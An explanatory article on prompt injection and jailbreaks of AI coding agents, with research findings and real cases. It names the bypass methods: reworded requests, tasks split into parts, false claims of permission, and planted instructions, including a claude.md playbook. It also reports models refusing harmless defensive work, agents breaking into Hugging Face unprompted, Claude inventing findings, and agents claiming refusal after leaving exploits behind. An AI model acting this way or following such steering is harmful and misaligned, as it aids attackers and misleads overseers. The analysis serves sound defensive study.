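# Prompt injection, bypassed AI guardrails and the case for restricting access to models

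## Tool-using models, guardrails, jailbreaks and prompt injection

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. In a chatbot, that text goes back to a person. A tool-using system, or agent, connects the model to software that lets it act, for example by reading files, running code or browsing the web. Companies that build these models add safeguards, or guardrails, to stop them from giving harmful help. Some guardrails are trained into the model, and others are separate software around it.

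A bypass is any way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. A jailbreak is a bypass that the model's own user carries out. Prompt injection means placing instructions in a model's input to override what its developer or user intended, and the person who places them may be a stranger to the user.

Prompt injection and jailbreaks both go back to at least 2022, but they can do more harm now that models use tools. Security researcher Ariel Fogel said in a 2026 conference talk, covered in Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*, that a successful injection used to produce a bad answer but can now set off a chain of real actions. A reported bypass can also make a product temporarily unavailable, as happened with Anthropic's model Fable 5 in June 2026.

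### One cycle of a coding agent

In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and five other national cyber agencies list the parts of an agent as a model, external tools, outside data sources, memory and a way of planning. Software connects these parts in a loop. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) explains that loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, using the example of a user who wants an architecture diagram in the README, the file that introduces a software project.

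The agent software first assembles a prompt, the whole text that the model will work from. Most of it is text that the user did not type for this request: general instructions for the model, a list of available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, and the current folder. The user's one-sentence request comes at the end.

The software then converts the prompt into tokens (numbers that stand for words or parts of words) and runs the model on them. The model outputs either a final message for the user or a request to use a tool. Here it outputs a request to run a command that prints the README. The model cannot open the file itself, so the software runs the command, adds the file's contents to the end of the prompt and runs the model again. This time the output might be a command that edits the file. The loop continues until the model produces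 a message for the user, and Bolin notes that a single turn could involve hundreds of tool calls.

By the second pass, the prompt contains text from the company that runs the model, whoever configured the agent, the user, and whoever wrote the README, who is a stranger if the project came from the internet.

The software does label each piece. OpenAI (2025) published the format it used to train its gpt-oss models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. Each message starts with a special marker and the name of a role, and ends with another marker. The messages follow one another in a single string. When instructions conflict, the model should give priority to the system message, then the developer, the user, its own earlier output and, last, tool output. Under that order, the user's requests should override a command inside a README.

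But the ordering is a tendency that training produces. No separate software checks where an instruction came from before the model acts on it, and the labels are tokens in the same sequence as the rest of the text. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much the labels matter. They trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, on passages that were identical except for their role labels. Then they put text that sounded like a user's request under the label for tool output. In one model, the probe gave an 87.6% probability that this text came from the user and 9.3% that it came from a tool, so the way the text sounded had outweighed its label. The success rate over 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data rose from 2% where the probes found the least role confusion to 70% where they found the most. Probes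 need access to a model's internals, so outsiders can take these measurements only on models with public weights.

### Who writes the instruction and who suffers

In September 2022 Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, would abandon a translation task if the sentence to translate contained an order to ignore the directions and write something else. Warning the model that the text might contain tricks did not help. A day later the programmer Simon Willison named the problem "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) and pointed out that companies were already building products by joining their own instructions to whatever a customer typed. He soon added the example of a recruitment startup's Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work. People got it to reveal its instructions and to threaten the president.

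In all these cases the attacker was the person typing. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed that someone else could attack real products by putting instructions where a model would later retrieve text, which they called indirect prompt injection. Microsoft's Bing Chat, for instance, had a sidebar that could summarise the page a user was viewing, and instructions on the page affected the model even when the user could not see them. Emails, public code and images could also carry instructions. The attacker needed no account with the AI company and no contact with the victim.

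| Term | Who writes the instruction | Who usually suffers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The model's own user | People outside the conversation, if the user acts on the help | A user talks a model into explaining something it should refuse to explain |
| Direct prompt injection | The user of an application | The business that built the application | A customer makes a company's bot disclose its private instructions |
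| Indirect (third-party) prompt injection | Someone who planted text where the model would find it | The user, or the user's employer | A job applicant hides an order to approve the application in a CV that a recruiter's system will process |

The top two rows overlap, and people in the field have never quite agreed on how to separate them. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit that publishes widely used rankings of software risks. An older edition of its *LLM01* gave "jailbreaking" as another name for direct prompt injection. Willison (2024) objected in *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* that the two are different, and that the test for prompt injection is whether someone has joined untrusted text to a trusted prompt. By this test, a user who argues a model out of its safety training when there is no developer's prompt to override has only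 jailbroken it. In a commercial product, which nearly always has a developer's prompt, the same message may well be both.

Indirect injection is much easier to distinguish from jailbreaking, and the distinction matters more in practice. The concern with a jailbreak is what a willing user can now do with the model's help, whereas in an indirect injection the user is generally the victim and the concern is what the agent had permission to do. In discussions of agents, "prompt injection" without a qualifier generally means indirect injection by a third party.

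A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked behaviour, while a narrow one works for a particular request or topic.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison took the name from SQL injection, a much older attack on databases. Programs use SQL to send commands to databases. Suppose a website looks up a visitor by pasting the username into a ready-made SQL command. A visitor can then enter a "username" that closes the quotation marks around it and adds a second command, such as one that deletes the table of users. The database will run this added text as a command when it should have treated it as data.

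Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with a blank for the username, and supplies the username separately. The database treats whatever fills the blank as a name, even if it looks like SQL, so the attack fails however clever the attacker is.

At first Willison hoped for a similar solution for language models, with one input for instructions and another for data. He soon heard that one version of GPT-3 already accepted separate inputs and was vulnerable anyway. Within days, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection". By April 2023 he thought the two-input solution was extremely difficult on the architectures of the time, and perhaps impossible.

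The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) discussed the comparison in December 2025, mainly to warn against it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, its technical director for platforms research, explains that a database runs commands and stores values as separate operations, so engineers can keep the two apart. A language model has only one operation, predicting the next token. Training a model to favour instructions over data, or marking the data, adds a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C concludes that total mitigation may never be possible. He worries that experienced security staff will hear "injection", expect an equivalent of the parameterised query, and build systems that depend on one. Filtering out known attack phrases is no substitute, because there are endless ways to reword them.

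OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, from June 2026, takes much the same position. Its reasoning, as summarised in Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, is that models treat the system prompt, the user's request and retrieved text as one stream of tokens, with no reliable way to mark some as commands and others as data. In August OWASP published a new ranking of risks in language-model applications. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, the ranking advises designers to assume that the boundary around a model's instructions will eventually fail, and to limit what the model can do when that happens.

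In the same ranking, practitioners put prompt injection first for the third year running, although it would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent injections, so few clean cases reach the public databases. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if practitioners were overrating the danger. The count affects estimates of how often attackers profit from the flaw, but not the argument that it exists.

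"May never" is also weaker than "cannot". Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) describes ASIDE, a research method that changes the numerical form of data tokens inside the model to help it distinguish data from instructions. The application, rather than the model, decides which text is which. This resembles a parameterised query more closely than anything available to Willison in 2022. The method requires additional training, and Red Hat calls it promising but not yet perfect. So the pessimism of the NCSC and OWASP applies to current models, but nobody has proved that it must apply to all future ones.

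### The confused deputy

David C suggests a different comparison, with what security engineers call a confused deputy. This is a trusted program that someone tricks into using, on their behalf, authority they lack. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an agent that handles a company's purchasing has broad access to the company's email, contracts and financial systems. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent relies on and uses it to get the agent to alter contracts and approve payments, which the attacker could not have done directly. The audit logs show a trusted agent doing things it had permission to do, which delays detection.

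With ordinary software, engineers can fix a confused deputy, for instance by having the program check on whose authority each request is made. An agent can't make that check reliably because its model has no sure way to identify the source of the text it processes, which is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable". His practical rule for estimating the damage is to assume the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools.

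### Layers of safeguards

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, describes the security of agents as a responsibility that model developers, the businesses that deploy the models and users all share. Between them they have these layers to work with:

- Training, in which the developer teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and to rank instructions by role.
- Standing instructions, which the developer or the deploying business puts at the start of the prompt.
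- Input classifiers, smaller automated systems that check requests and block those they judge harmful.
- Output classifiers, which do the same for what the model produces.
- Permissions and sandboxes, ordinary software limits on which files, networks and commands the agent can reach.
- Human approval, where a person confirms a risky action before the agent carries it out.
- Monitoring, in which staff or software search the records for signs of an attack.
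- Access restriction, meaning any limit on who may use the model, from vetting of users to complete withdrawal.

All of these guardrails can fail. Classifiers are often language models too, and Red Hat asks why someone who can trick the main model couldn't also trick the classifier. Classifiers also block some harmless requests, partly because developers often set a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks so that it misses fewer harmful ones. Sandboxes don't depend on a model's judgement, but they can leave some tools uncovered. Bolin explains that the sandbox in Codex covers only the command-line tool that comes with the product, so any tools that users connect from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits.

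### Vulnerabilities, exploits and the two uses of finding a flaw

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses one. A proof of concept is a minimal demonstration of an exploit that shows the flaw is real but is often far from a working attack. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue that gives each listed flaw its own identifier. A flaw can be listed even if nobody has used it in an attack.

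Help Net Security cites CVE-2025-59532, a flaw in Codex that let the agent's own output change the boundary of its sandbox. Another flaw, CVE-2026-22708, affected the coding tool Cursor. An attacker could tamper with the agent's working environment so that harmless-looking commands, which Cursor approved automatically, delivered the attacker's code.

Agents can also look for vulnerabilities in other people's software, where helpful and harmful uses are hard to tell apart. Attackers and defenders both start by searching the code for places where it mishandles input and testing whether the flaws are real. A proof of concept lets the software's maintainers confirm a flaw and check that their repair works, but it also gives attackers a head start. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warns that malicious actors already build AI models into their operations to automate reconnaissance and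 develop attack tools.

Defenders and attackers both look for flaws in software, and their work differs only after they find one. Defenders then have to write a patch, test it and get it installed wherever the software runs, while an attacker needs a reliable exploit and a target that has not installed the patch. A request to find the memory errors in a file could come from either of them, and its wording may not show which. A safeguard that blocks every such request also blocks the people who repair software, but allowing them all will help some attackers.

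Security specialists use "uplift" to mean what a bypassed model adds to an attacker's abilities beyond the tools already available. If a free scanner would have found the same flaw just as quickly, the uplift from that finding is close to zero, even though the attacker did bypass the model's guardrails.

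## Working out how the safeguards were passed

Anyone estimating how much uplift a bypass gave an attacker first needs to know how the bypass happened, and a headline that calls it a "jailbreak" leaves out most of that. To find out, it helps to ask four questions in this order: who wrote the decisive instruction, whether the user wanted the result, which safeguard failed, and whether a tool carried out an action or the model only produced text.

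### The four questions

The decisive instruction is the one without which the model would have behaved as its developer intended. Investigators can often find it by removing a suspect passage and running the task again. Ye and colleagues sort attacks by whether they come through the user's messages or a tool's output. This channel is a good clue to who wrote the instruction, but it can mislead. A user might copy a paragraph from a web page into the chat without noticing that it contains an instruction written by someone else. A user might also write instructions into a file for their own agent to read, which is a jailbreak even though the text reaches the model through a tool.

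Some incidents happen without a decisive instruction. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack as "completely self-directed". Better defences against jailbreaks would do little to stop an agent that misbehaves without anyone steering it.

A user who wanted the result is the person to stop, while one who didn't is a victim who may have a data leak to deal with. The user's original request is usually the best evidence of what they wanted, though what they did with the output also helps.

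It is harder to tell which safeguard failed. It could be the model's trained refusal, a check on the input or output, or the permissions on the agent's tools. From outside, a refusal by the model can look much like a block by a separate classifier. Saebo and colleagues recorded which was which. They gave ten models 430 tasks built on known vulnerabilities and security competitions, and for each task asked for an analysis, a proof of concept and an exploit. Seven of the models were closed, meaning that outsiders can use them only through a company's service. Of the 5,614 refusals from those seven, 99.5% came from the provider's filters or from an automatic switch to another model. Someone who gets past a model's trained refusal may therefore still have to get past the main safeguard. The figure doesn't show whether the models would have complied without the filters, because a filter that acts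 first leaves the model no chance to refuse.

The timing of a block suggests which check produced it. Nearly all the blocks on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came immediately, as they would if a check on the request had caused them. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 used about 247,000 tokens on average before a filter stopped it, so something that came up during the work probably triggered the filter.

In June 2026, Anthropic disputed a hacker's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. The hacker, known as Pliny the Liberator, had announced the jailbreak and posted screenshots shortly after the model's launch. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company replied that Pliny had only coaxed the model into continuing after it refused in conversation, and had not disabled the separate classifiers that guard against the worst uses. It also said that some of the outputs had not come from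 Fable 5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that answer, and outsiders cannot check it from screenshots alone.

It is also possible that the developer never intended to block the behaviour, in which case no safeguard failed. Anthropic has published a list of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block, and fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities is among the permitted uses.

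The last question is about consequences. A list of flaws has no effect until somebody uses it, whereas a command that an agent has run has already had its effect. There are degrees in between. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) grade requests by how much of an attack the model would handle. In their example, scanning a codebase for common vulnerabilities is a minimal contribution, writing exploits for the vulnerabilities it finds is a meaningful one, and also finding targets and running the exploits against them is close to full automation.

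An agent's final message is poor evidence of whether the safeguards held. Saebo and colleagues found 12 runs in which the agent ended with a refusal after leaving a working proof of concept or exploit in its workspace. Investigators therefore need the agent's files and command log as well as the conversation.

### Why steering works

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two general explanations for why jailbreaks work, and supported them by using each to construct new jailbreaks. The first is competing objectives: developers train a model both to follow instructions helpfully and to be safe, and an attacker can word a request so that the model puts helpfulness ahead of safety. The second is mismatched generalisation: a model learns its abilities from a vast amount of text but its caution from much less, so it can understand and carry out some requests that resemble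 nothing in its safety training. Researchers still use both ideas. For example, *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) treats phrases such as "for research" as a case of competing objectives.

#### A harmful aim restated as a legitimate task

Defenders and attackers often ask for the same work, so the model has to judge a request largely by how it is described. Linder and colleagues gave three leading models two requests for the same alarming actions: finding files of credentials in a company's cloud storage, copying them and clearing the logs. All three models refused when the preamble was openly malicious and complied when it was not.

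The wording of a request affects whether a model refuses it, even when everyone asking is honest. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 prompts from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. Models refused 30.5% of the prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. But a list of such words predicted refusals only slightly better than chance, while a numerical representation of the whole prompt's meaning predicted them well. The models seemed to be refusing whatever resembled harmful material in general. A request that describes the same work in ordinary maintenance terms resembles that material less and is more likely to be answered. The models date from 2024, so the percentages are out of date.

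The request that led to the June 2026 order against Fable 5 also used ordinary maintenance language, according to Fortune (2026), though people dispute whether it was a jailbreak.

#### A job split into harmless-looking parts

Some harmful tasks can be split into parts that honest users also request. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) explains that checking each request separately can't stop such an attack without also blocking those users. The provider has to remember earlier requests and work out which ones belong together, which an attacker can make difficult by using several accounts that the provider can't connect. If honest requests also come from new, unconnected accounts, any tightening of the defence must block more honest users. The problem extends to agents, and the benchmark in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) has 253 harmful agent tasks, each split into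 three to nine parts that should look benign in isolation.

Splitting a job within a single conversation is less reliable, because the earlier pieces remain in the model's context. In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) put 75 real security questions to eight models, first directly and then at the end of a scripted dialogue that approached the task in stages. Overall compliance fell from 74.2% to 57.2%, though two models became more compliant. When a model switched from complying to refusing, its answer mentioned the earlier dialogue about half the time.

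Cisco's researchers got a different result from Yang and colleagues when they let attackers continue after the first prompt. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that, across 15 closed models, their attack success rates ranged from 2.2% to 64.9% with single prompts and from 7.9% to 88.3% over several turns. The results may differ because Yang and colleagues used fixed scripts that included the original request, while a real attacker can adapt to each reply.

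#### A claim of authorisation that the model cannot check

A penetration test, in which a company pays someone to break into its systems, would be a crime without the company's permission. A model that ignored all claims of permission would wrongly refuse honest testers. But the model receives these claims only as text, and an impostor can type the same words.

Models have responded inconsistently to users' claims of authority. In the student competition, they refused 21.8% of prompts that stated the user's authority and 11.6% of the others, and removing the statement from the kind of prompt that had been refused lowered the rate. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks. Saebo and colleagues tested five newer models with several introductions, including ones from a penetration tester and a student with a lab assignment. Three of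 the models hardly changed their responses. Opus 5.5 still refused every risky request but also refused more safe ones, while GPT-5.6 Terra accepted more risky ones. A false claim can therefore backfire, but it is easy to try, and attackers whose chat logs Cisco Talos recovered often succeeded just by saying that they owned the target.

#### Text from a file or web page treated as an instruction

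Rewording, splitting and false claims mislead a model about what the user is trying to do, while planted text misleads it about who is speaking. Red Hat compares planted text to social engineering, in which a fraudster gets an employee to act by posing as a colleague. Ye and colleagues found that imitating the style of a source the model trusts matters more than the argument. When they rewrote injected passages to keep the reasoning but remove that style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Absurd justifications in that style worked about as well as plausible ones.

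### One list of flaws, obtained in three ways

Suppose a coding agent can read the source code of a file-transfer program, and the agent's developer wants the safeguards to prevent searches for security flaws. On three occasions the agent lists the same five flaws. In the first case, the user described the search as routine maintenance. In the second, the user falsely claimed that the program's owner had hired them to test it. In the third, the user only wanted the documentation updated, but someone had planted an instruction in the code repository telling any agent that read it to list the flaws and post them on a public page.

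| | Reworded request | False claim of permission | Planted instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the decisive instruction? | The user | The user | A stranger |
| Did the user want the result? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Which safeguard failed? | Trained refusal and the input check, which accepted the description; the output check, if there was one | Trained refusal, or any check that gave weight to the claim | Training to rank instructions by source; tool permissions, if the agent posted the list |
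| Text or action? | Text | Text | Action, if the agent posted the list |
| Where to look for a remedy | The model and its classifiers | Checks on who the user is | Limits on the agent's tools |

The developer could counter reworded requests by making the safeguards depend less on how users describe their task. Linder and colleagues recommend judging requests by their technical content and ignoring the stated purpose. Checking the output would also help, since a list of flaws looks the same however the user asked for it. These changes would block more requests from programmers doing real maintenance, and the developer might reasonably decide that a list like this one isn't worth blocking.

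Judging a request by its content doesn't expose a false claim of permission, because an honest tester would ask for the same content, quite possibly in the same words. The provider could instead check the user's identity and their agreement with the program's owner outside the conversation, and then disregard anything users say in the chat about their permission. Anthropic has taken roughly this position on Fable 5, and expects to block penetration testing and similar work until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows to be legitimate.

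Vetting users would not stop the planted instruction, because the user is honest and the attacker doesn't need an account. Suspending the user's account would punish the victim. The harm depends on whether the agent could post to a public page without the user's approval. If it couldn't, the list would appear only on the user's screen, and the attacker wouldn't see it. If it could, the user needs to remove the planted text, take down the page and find out what else the agent did in that session.

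Attackers can combine methods, for example by putting a false claim of permission inside planted text. That is a reason to ask first who wrote the text. The claim would come from a stranger, so checking the user's credentials would miss the problem.

### What a usable report contains

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the June 2026 order, says that the government's letter gave no specific details and that the company had received only "verbal evidence" of a bypass. Nobody can answer the four questions reliably from a spoken summary. Anthropic had to work from a report that it believed was behind the order.

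The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, has proposed a standing government process for such reports. Under the plan in CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), officials would reproduce each attack and its variants and try them on other companies' models. For that they would need:

- Full transcripts, from the first message to the last, with every refusal and tool output. The final exchange can mislead. Yang and colleagues put the same 50 ambiguous requests to eight models after invented histories in which the assistant had already refused or agreed. Compliance was 57.8% after the refusals and 81.0% after the agreements.
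- The exact model version, and which model produced each answer. When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, the service passes it to the weaker Opus 4.8, so an answer obtained through Fable 5 may come from a different model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), users now get a notice when this happens.
- The settings, including any standing instructions, the agent software, the reasoning level, the limit on tokens and the classifiers in force. A test without the public product's classifiers reveals little about that product. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which pays outsiders for jailbreaks, gives them a version with the live classifiers for this reason among others.
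- The tools enabled and their permissions, with copies of the files and pages that the agent read. Without these, investigators may be unable to find a planted instruction.
- The number of attempts, including failures, and the number of turns in each. One success in three tries is a different finding from one in three thousand. Cisco's ranking of models also changed between single prompts and longer conversations.
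- The human work between steps. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who reviewed the Fable 5 report at Anthropic's request, wrote that the researchers had turned the model's output into test scripts through a "multistep and manual process", in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes. A reader who saw only the finished scripts would credit the model with too much.

A report should also include the model's response to the same request made plainly. If the model answers the plain request too, the elaborate prompt didn't bypass anything. The output also needs testing, because models can produce convincing exploits that don't work. Saebo and colleagues ran each proof of concept they checked against both the flawed program and a repaired version, and accepted it only if it worked on the first and failed on the second. This rules out scripts that crash the program for an unrelated reason.

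Publishing this evidence would give the technique to anyone who wanted it, so most of it stays private. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not reveal a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed it. So outsiders have to rely on the developer's account or the finder's, and both have a stake in how serious the bypass looks. CNAS proposes that two US government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, run the process and decide what to make public.

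## Cases in which steered models found or exploited vulnerabilities

Developers and the people who find bypasses keep most of the evidence private, so the public record of real attacks is patchy. It comes from AI companies investigating their own customers, from security firms, and from chat logs that attackers carelessly left exposed. Most of these firms have a product to sell or a reputation to defend. Where the method of bypassing the safeguards is known, it was simple, and the person who steered the model was nearly always the model's own user.

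### The espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

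The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were using it for defensive testing. They also built software that divided each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and gave the jobs to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the instance doing it was not shown the attack's larger purpose.

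A human chose each target, and Claude did most of what followed. In one sequence, Claude scanned a target's systems and found a flaw that let outsiders make a server send requests on their behalf. It wrote an exploit, checked that it worked and reported back. After an operator approved the attack, Claude used the exploit to get in and began exploring the internal network. Claude spent between one and four hours on this sequence, while the operator spent between two and ten minutes.

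Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, based on the pattern and pace of the activity, which peaked at several operations per second. People still made the important decisions, approving each move from scouting to attack and choosing which data to take. Claude contributed no new techniques. The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source penetration testing tools, and Claude let it work faster and at a larger scale.

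Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting credentials that didn't work or presenting public information as a critical discovery. The operators had to spend time checking everything, which Anthropic regarded as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, at least with the models of 2025.

The sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations. Only Anthropic has the full logs, and its report includes no victims' names or transcripts, so outsiders can't check the 80–90% figure. The company had some incentive to present its model as capable and its investigators as alert, but it also admitted that its safeguards had failed for long enough to let several intrusions succeed.

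### The breach of Mexican government systems

The Israeli start-up Gambit Security was testing new ways to observe hackers online when it found publicly accessible traces of an attack on Mexican government systems, including long conversations between the attacker and Claude. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), Gambit found evidence that the attacker had exploited at least 20 vulnerabilities and taken 150 gigabytes of data, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Gambit lists the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute, several state governments and Monterrey's water utility among the victims.

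The attacker first told Claude that the work was for a bug bounty, a scheme in which an organisation pays outsiders to report flaws. Claude objected when the instructions included deleting logs, pointing out that real bounty hunters need to document what they do. The attacker then stopped arguing and supplied a detailed playbook. According to Thomson Reuters, they did this three minutes after the suspicious prompts, by asking Claude to add a penetration-testing cheat sheet to claude.md, a project file that Claude Code loads as trusted context. After that Claude mostly complied, although Anthropic says it still refused occasionally. This was a jailbreak rather than a prompt injection, because the attacker was instructing their own agent.

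Claude then ran thousands of commands on government networks. Dragos, an industrial security firm, helped Gambit investigate the intrusion at the water utility and examined more than 350 recovered files, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes a 17,000-line script by Claude with 49 modules, all built on publicly available techniques. Claude kept revising the script as parts of it failed.

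The attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment. While mapping the utility's office network, Claude found a server that linked the network to the systems for monitoring and controlling industrial machinery, and flagged it as a valuable target. It researched the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them in bulk. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems. Dragos concluded that Claude had added no new methods but had cut the time needed to build tools from days or weeks to hours.

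The jailbreak is better established than the number of stolen records or the full list of victims. Anthropic acknowledged it and banned the accounts, and a second firm has examined the files. Other details are in dispute. Gambit says the attacker consulted ChatGPT about moving through networks and choosing credentials, while OpenAI says its tools refused the attempts that broke its rules. Dragos found that OpenAI's models had processed collected data and written it up in Spanish, so they evidently did some of the work. The electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco denied that its systems were affected. Gambit published its findings together with news of $61 million in funding, which gave it a reason to play them up.

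### Google's report of an exploit built with AI

In May 2026 Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI. A zero-day exploit uses a vulnerability that the software's makers do not yet know about. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), this one was a Python program that got around two-factor authentication, the extra check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for administering computers. A criminal group planned to use it on many targets at once.

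Google told the tool's makers about the flaw, and they have since patched it. Google says only that its discovery "may have prevented" the attack, in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*. The criminals had also made errors in implementing the exploit, which probably hindered them.

The published evidence of AI involvement comes from the code. The journalist Bonifield mentions a "hallucinated" severity score, a standard rating of the flaw's seriousness that a model had apparently made up. According to a Fortune passage quoted in beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, the hackers used a model both to find the flaw and to exploit it, and Google does not think the model was its own Gemini.

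This case is good evidence that AI can help criminals exploit an unknown flaw, but weak evidence about bypasses. Without the prompts or the model's name, nobody can tell which safeguards the group faced. It might have bypassed a closed model's safeguards or downloaded an open model that had none left.

The same problem affects much of the rest of Google's report. The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* lists state-sponsored groups from China, North Korea and Russia that used AI for vulnerability research, along with malware that calls Gemini while it runs. Larsen, a member of Google's team, writes in *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* that attackers are moving from simple experiments to industrial-scale use. This describes how widespread the use of AI has become, not how often safeguards fail.

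### The prompt logs that Cisco Talos recovered

In an analysis from August 2026, Cisco Talos, the threat intelligence group of the networking company Cisco, studied prompt histories and related files from machines that ran Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Gemini. Hackers had accidentally exposed these files online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), and most of the models involved were closed.

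Talos found that attackers usually just claimed to have permission, often by saying that they owned the equipment, and the model complied without proof. Others called the job a bug bounty or a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking contest with purpose-built targets. Some wrote the claim into the agent's memory so that it applied to every later session. Talos found no elaborate encodings or trick prompts.

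One Chinese-speaking operator pointed an agent at what seemed to be live AI and video-streaming services, including surveillance-camera platforms, while repeatedly describing the work as a capture-the-flag exercise. Over two long sessions, the agent took more than 4,200 actions. It discovered that outsiders could reach recordings directly through the media service, and wrote software to play and save the streams. When the operator asked for more, the agent tried and failed to take over a server using exploit code for an alleged new flaw in NGINX, a widely used web server program. The operator mostly supplied goals and credentials, with an occasional hint.

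A toolkit called Hephaestus instead relied on splitting tasks among more than a dozen specialised agents, none of which had the whole objective. It also had 15 numbered playbooks, and its operators preferred neutral verbs to ones that openly described attacks. They broke into a series of organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found little or no sign that any model had objected.

Elsewhere in the logs, models refused some requests. One would not test a company's systems until the user produced a bug bounty page or a written scope. Another refused to run an NGINX exploit against a live website, but in other conversations the same operator only had to say something like "my own server" to get password attacks started. In one of that operator's attacks, the agent tried about 1.9 million passwords on a WordPress site, and none worked.

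Refusals also came late or failed to prevent an attack. An operator with little understanding of programming got a model to build a tool for flooding websites with traffic by saying it was for testing a home network. The model began to object when the real purpose became clear, but it had already delivered the basic tool. A Spanish-speaking attacker gave up on a model that refused to probe apps on the messaging service Telegram and switched to an uncensored one. The new agent copied a database with more than 1,300 users from one of the apps.

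Talos's conclusion that guardrails gave little protection fits these examples, but nobody can calculate a success rate because Talos does not give the total number of logs, attackers or requests. Its sample consists of people careless enough to expose their files, and may well leave out the most skilled. Talos also could not always tell whether people who claimed to have permission were lying. Some of these claims were probably true, since one workspace with more than 40 catalogued findings appeared to belong to a legitimate researcher working within a real bounty programme.

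The controlled tests by Campbell and colleagues and by Saebo and colleagues had more mixed results, and claims of authority sometimes made models more cautious. Persistence could explain part of the difference, because an attacker whose first story fails can try another story or another model, whereas a test records how a model responds to a fixed prompt.

How much a bypass helps attackers can also depend heavily on their skill. In Talos's sample, novices ended up with crude tools that they struggled to repair or improve, while experienced attackers built effective platforms for breaking into systems.

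### Attempts to hijack other people's agents

In every case so far where the method is known, attackers steered models they were using themselves. Cases in which planted text led someone else's agent to exploit a flaw are rare, and the best-known candidate, hackerbot-claw, mostly doesn't fit that description.

Hackerbot-claw was an account on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Outsiders can propose a change to a project by opening a pull request, and many projects run automatic checks, called workflows, on each proposal. If a workflow runs the outsider's code with the project's permissions, the outsider can use those permissions. In late February and early March 2026, the account searched for workflows with this kind of weakness. In *hackerbot-claw*, Sharma (2026) lists seven targets, including projects from Microsoft, Datadog and Aqua Security.

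Most of the attacks did not involve an AI model on the victim's side. At Datadog, for example, the attacker hid a command in a file's name, and the workflow pasted the name into a script, which ran the command. The worst damage was to Trivy, Aqua Security's widely used vulnerability scanner. The attacker stole an access token through a workflow, made the project private and deleted years of releases.

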